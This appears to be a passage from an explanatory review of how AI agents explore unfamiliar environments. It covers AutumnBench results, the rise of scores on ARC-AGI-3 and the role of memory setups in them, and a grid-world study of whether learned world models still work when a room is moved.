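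Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules while exploring but scored 25.6% on the test, so missed rules can't fully explain the low scores. It may have triggered rules without noticing them, or noticed them and drawn the wrong conclusion. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept the rules they had first inferred after the test contradicted them, which could happen even to a model that had collected excellent data.

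Memory is another possible cause. The models could see the whole record of the interaction and keep notes, but the software did not pass their earlier reasoning on to the next turn. They had to reconstruct from their notes why they had tried something.

Swapping exploration data between people and models would help separate these causes, much as ExORL separates explorers from learners. A model could take the test after watching a recording of a person's exploration, and a person could take it after watching a model's. If the models did much better with human recordings, their exploration would be a large part of the problem. If they did no better, the problem would be how they interpreted the data.

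### An explorer that knows the type of test

Exploration in AutumnBench is reward-free, but the agent starts with some idea of its task. An agent expecting a planning test can concentrate on what the controls do, while one expecting change detection has reason to learn how every object normally behaves, including objects nobody can control. Neither can rehearse the answer, because the details of the test remain hidden.

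Like SENSEI, these explorers have a rough idea of the coming tasks and can collect data accordingly. This makes the test easier than one in which the type of question is also unknown.

It also limits what we can conclude from the scores about goal-independent models. Each attempt has one exploration followed by one test, and the three tests for a world are separate problems. An agent could do well on all three by exploring the same world in three different ways. Checking whether a single exploration is enough for every type of question would require the agent to explore once, before learning the question types, and then take all three tests.

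### ARC-AGI-3 and newer models

The five original models date from 2025. Opus 4.6 raised the best overall score from 27.5% to 39.9%, although change detection did not improve, but it is also well behind the current frontier. Results on another interactive test suggest that the AutumnBench results for language models are now badly out of date.

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of general intelligence for AI, announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and win. At launch, people could solve every game, while ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored below 1%.

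ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how quickly scores rose. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

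The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version of the model had a best score of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With no extra reasoning effort, the adapted setup still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%.

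GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the model's official score of 7.8% to the loss of its reasoning after each action. AutumnBench's models worked under much the same restriction, so the software used to run them may explain part of their deficit.

GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public, so the comparison is with typical successful players.

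ARC Prize also reports that Astra modeled the games in its notes, which contained compact rules for how objects behaved, the objects' positions, and plans for the next moves. In a separate test where it could run its own code, it wrote simulators and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what it observed. Claude 4 Sonnet had also kept notes on the blue cell, but it did not compare acting with waiting, so it could not find its mistake before the test.

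ARC-AGI-3, however, doesn't test reward-free exploration. The agent knows from the start that there is something to win, and it learns that it has found the goal when it finishes a level. Its score depends on how few actions it takes, so exploring parts of the game that don't help it win lowers its score. An efficient player might learn very little about a door it never needed to open. The agent also doesn't get a different goal in the same game afterwards, which would test what else it had learned.

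The games are also deterministic, whereas many of AutumnBench's worlds involve chance. Still, current models can learn unfamiliar rules from a few interactions, and the 2025 results are not evidence against this. These models would probably do much better on AutumnBench's planning problems, but their performance on change detection is harder to predict. Among the six models that Warrier and colleagues compared, planning scores correlated closely with scores on a software engineering test, but change-detection scores hardly did.

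### The same rules in another room

A learned model can fail when the environment changes, even if every rule stays the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world for 100,000 steps, then froze the models and measured their predictions in three other rooms. Turning and moving forward worked the same way in every room. The agents trained with a task reward, so this was not reward-free exploration, but it raises the same question of whether a model still works in a new environment.

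How accurately the agents predicted in the new rooms depended on how they perceived their position. Some agents received coordinates on a map of the whole world, some received the distances to the nearest obstacles in front, behind and on either side, and some received both. Prediction errors rose considerably for the agents with coordinates and stayed much steadier for those with distances. Agents with both were in between.

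The new rooms differed in both layout and location, so Mesbah and Wu also tested each change separately. In one test they kept the layout and moved the entire room 26 or 39 cells to one side. Movement worked the same way as before, but the models that relied on coordinates became less accurate, and the longer shift reduced their accuracy more. They had learned what "forward" does at particular coordinates, and the new coordinates were outside the range they had seen.

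When the room stayed in place but its obstacles moved, these models could not avoid some errors, because coordinates alone don't reveal where the obstacles are now. The distance measurements do reveal nearby obstacles, but the researchers chose them knowing they would be less sensitive to a move, so results with them show what is possible under favourable conditions. TD-MPC learns its own internal description of its observations, but this did not reliably solve the problem.

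More exploration of the first room would not have solved the coordinate problem, because even an agent that visited every cell, tried every action and fully satisfied Jin and colleagues' coverage condition would have data from only one range of coordinates. The agent would need either a description of its surroundings that stays the same when the room moves or experience of several rooms. WAKER provides the second by choosing among many training environments.
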